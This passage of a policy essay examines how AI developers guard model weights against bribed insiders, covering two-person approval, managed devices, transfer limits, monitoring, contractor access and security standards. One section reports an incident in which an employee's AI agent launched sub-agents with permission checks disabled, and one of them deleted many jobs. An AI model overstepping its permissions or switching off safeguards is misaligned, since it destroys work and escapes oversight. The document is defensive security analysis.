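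A shared grievance would have a similar effect. Suppose layoffs or a scandal raise *p* to 1 percent in one year out of ten, and nobody would accept a bribe in the other nine. The average *p* is still 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one accomplice among 50 people falls slightly, to about 4 percent, but the chance of at least two rises to 0.9 percent. A developer that relies on two people checking each other therefore has reason to care about staff morale.

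Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. Its 2024 plans also included temporary access with as few permissions as possible, and research tools that work without direct access to the weights.

A researcher without standing access may have to wait before investigating a problem, and the few people with it may spend much of their time helping others. Limiting access is easier in customer support, where a system can let agents open only the records of customers who have contacted them. This would slow an agent photographing 200 accounts a day.

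### Two-person approval

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources, according to its February 2026 Risk Report. The 2024 plans also required the requester to give a reason and confirm the request with a hardware device.

Under a two-person rule, an attacker who has bribed one employee needs either a second accomplice or an approver who believes the employee's excuse. Deceiving the approver is probably easier. A researcher can usually think of a good reason to need access, and a busy colleague who sees many such requests may approve them without much thought, as people do with login prompts. The chance of defeating a real two-person rule is therefore probably higher than the model's 0.12 percent.

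Approving an employee's access does not control what they do afterward, so a developer could require separate approval for copying model weights out of their usual environment. It should also require two people to change the approval rules or turn off logging, because otherwise a single bribed administrator could remove the safeguard.

The main drawback of requiring a second employee's approval is delay, especially at night or in a small team. If the rule covers too many routine tasks, employees will start approving everything, so it works best for rare and dangerous actions. These should include resetting a researcher's login, which a bribed help-desk agent could otherwise do alone. Some employees may feel that the company distrusts them, but the rule also protects them from threats, because they can truthfully tell a criminal that they cannot act alone.

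### Managed devices

Two of the ten security controls in Anthropic's February report together work against the kind of sale Lapsus$ advertised for. Only company-managed devices can log in to systems containing model weights, and only approved software can run on employees' devices. Anthropic also rejects requests from unapproved network locations to operate on sensitive resources, and makes employees with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour.

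With these controls, the attacker needs an employee to carry out the theft in person, perhaps with instructions over the phone. Fewer people would probably agree to that than to sharing a password. The controls inconvenience researchers, who often want to try new software and may have to wait for approval. They also rule out personal computers for much of the work.

### Limits on bulk copying

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, which slows the theft of model weights because they can take up several terabytes. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits per second, copying five terabytes would take about 46 days. A slow theft can still succeed if nobody notices it. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, uploaded confidential files for almost a year.

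Such limits do not protect secrets that someone can explain in a conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which can leak through a brief discussion or a glimpse of a screen. It identifies 44 ways to steal such insights. A bribed researcher could describe a training method from memory, or photograph it as the Coinbase agents photographed customer records.

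Limits on data transfers intrude little on privacy because they apply to data rather than to people. But developers have legitimate reasons to move model weights between data centers, and every exception to the limits gives an insider a possible way to steal the weights, so exceptions for large transfers are good candidates for two-person approval.

### Monitoring

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development work, and plans to use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behavior by insiders, both people and AI systems.

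An incident from 2026 showed a gap in Anthropic's monitoring of employees' AI use. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second risk report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared.

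The deletion was apparently an accident, but a bribed employee could have exploited the same gap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists insiders as a main threat and argues that internal AI models amplify this threat. An employee's agent could search a company's files much faster than Lapsus$ members could by hand. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. By the end of August, it had also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

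Decoys are a cheaper kind of monitoring. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights that trigger an alert when someone opens them. False alarms should be rare because honest employees have little reason to touch them, and the company does not have to watch anyone's ordinary work. A bribed employee who knows which files are fake can avoid them.

Broader monitoring produces more false alarms. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 employees takes a bribe during a year, and a monitoring system catches that person but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Investigators would have 11 suspects, ten of them innocent. If each alert led to a hostile interview, the system could quickly damage trust.

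A developer can make monitoring less intrusive by recording who opens sensitive systems and what data leaves them, without reading employees' private messages. It probably won't find proof of a bribe this way, but it only needs to spot unusual access to stop a theft.

### The same terms for contractors

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed two failures involving outside workers who rate and label its models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, it ran these workers' conversations without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to rud.is. The setting that disabled them also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had access, and only the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

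A few contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, then cut off access within 90 minutes. This may be the Mythos incident that Bloomberg reported that April, though the details differ. The accounts do not mention a bribe.

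Anthropic acknowledged that its February risk assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". To hold contractors to the same terms as employees, Anthropic would have to log their access as it logs employees' access, and require managed devices for equally sensitive work. Contractors should also be able to report a bribe offer directly to the developer and receive the same reward as employees, because they may fear that their employer would conceal the offer to keep the client.

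Equally thorough vetting is unrealistic for such a large workforce. If each of 50,000 people had a 0.1 percent chance of accepting a bribe, about 50 would accept. Even if vetting removed 90 percent of them, about five would remain. Developers therefore have to give ordinary contractors' accounts access to very little. Giving everyone a managed computer would be expensive, and heavy monitoring can create its own risks, as the theft of contractors' screenshots from Mercor showed.

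### What published standards ask about insiders

The RAND report introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that describe how capable an attacker a developer can withstand. It also identified 38 methods of attack and estimated which kinds of attackers could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

In *Security*, a 2025 talk, a co-leader of a group working on SL5 described the levels more simply. At SL1 a developer can keep out amateurs, at SL3 it can deal with criminal syndicates or insider threats, and at SL5 it can withstand a government that has made it a priority target. By that description, a developer would need SL3 to deal with a Lapsus$-style gang that has bribed an employee, and may need SL5 if a government recruits one of its researchers.

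Several groups have tried to work out what Security Level 5 (SL5) would require. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project that covers insider security as well as cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national program with personnel security as one of its five parts.

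*SL5 Standard for AI Security* has the most specific requirements for staff. As an employee's access becomes more sensitive, monitoring increases from periodic checks to close observation of how they use restricted systems. Their obligations increase from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to restrictions that continue after they leave. The standard also requires two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models.

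The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, applies to providers whose models pose systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the appropriate security measures depend on the provider's stated "Security Goal", but include protection against insider threats, unauthorized network access and the theft of unreleased model weights. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also counts insider risk among the chapter's requirements.

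Companies that sign the code accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. How well this protects against a bribed researcher will depend heavily on the goal each company sets and on how strictly regulators interpret "state of the art".

### Which insiders developers promise to guard against

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to protecting model weights against criminal syndicates and insider threats, while others had made no public security commitments. A promise to guard against insiders may still exclude the employees an attacker would most like to bribe, as Anthropic's does.

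Anthropic protects its most capable models with a set of safeguards called ASL-3. Until May 2025, the only people it explicitly said these safeguards did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

"Sophisticated" is a misleading word here, because Anthropic's definition depends on access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The February 2026 report therefore divides insiders roughly as follows:

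| Insider | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|
| Support agent who cannot request access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Researcher who can request temporary access to them | No |
| Engineer with persistent access to them | No |
| Employee recruited by a state program that targets Anthropic | No |
| Cloud provider's technician with access to the servers | Disputed |

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about the 2025 policy, addresses the last row. It argues that "insiders" cannot reasonably include the staff of Amazon or Google, so Anthropic must still protect its weights against them. Anthropic's definition refers to access to systems but doesn't make clear whose employees count. The dispute matters in practice because cloud companies employ far more people than Anthropic could vet.

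Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders still applied in August 2026. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic mentions the exclusion only in the record of past changes and promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. But according to rud.is, Anthropic again put sophisticated insiders out of scope in its August Risk Report. It acknowledged there that it did not meet the higher standard needed to stop them or the most capable states, and said that no other leading developer did either.

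When Anthropic widened the exclusion, it said its main concern about chemical and biological weapons was that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's restrictions, than through theft. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much.

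This reasoning is less convincing for a gang like Lapsus$, which published much of what it stole. One bribed employee would be enough to put the weights online, where anyone could download them. The argument is stronger if insider theft is very unlikely, but that depends partly on how well Anthropic restrains the insiders it has excluded.

Despite the exclusion, these employees are still subject to two-person approval, copying limits and the other measures, which apply to anyone requesting the weights. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten listed in the August report. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes off other ways to get its models without safeguards.

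Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stricter protection once AI can fully automate research or greatly speed it up. At that point, it wants developers to ensure that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation regardless of what competitors do. It thinks AI could reach that point as early as the start of 2027, while its target date for broadly strengthening its own security is 1 July 2027.

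### Slower research, lost staff and silenced whistleblowers

Strict security slows a company down. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Some researchers also left their usual projects. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Bribery was one of many threats this effort addressed, so controls aimed only at insiders should disrupt work less.

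Complete isolation would slow work more. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company doubted in May that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its update gave no figure for the reduction. Developers can limit the delay by reserving the strictest controls for model weights and giving researchers tools that rarely require direct access to the weights.

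Strict controls could also drive researchers to a competitor with fewer rules. Anthropic similarly argues that if careful developers slow down alone, those with the weakest protections will determine the pace of AI development. Common standards would reduce this problem because researchers could not escape the controls by changing jobs. Restrictions that continue after someone leaves are harder to justify because they could discourage good people from applying.

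The danger to whistleblowers is more serious. The logs can look much the same whether an employee copies documents for a gang or to show a regulator that the company is hiding a risk. Managers could also misuse an insider-threat program to find out who has been criticizing them.

Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible violations anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. These promises would be more reliable if the people who run the monitoring had no access to records of who uses the reporting channel.

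Limiting employees' access to information also limits what they can report. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance would see its Risk Reports without redactions. It now promises the full version to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to the rest, partly because the company is growing. Yet its policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading.

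A company would still find it hard to keep two hundred readers quiet. Anthropic also shares every section with outside reviewers in some cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers AI that can automate research. Companies can more easily justify keeping research methods and weights secret than keeping risks secret, because employees rarely need a copy of the weights to show that a company has broken its promises.
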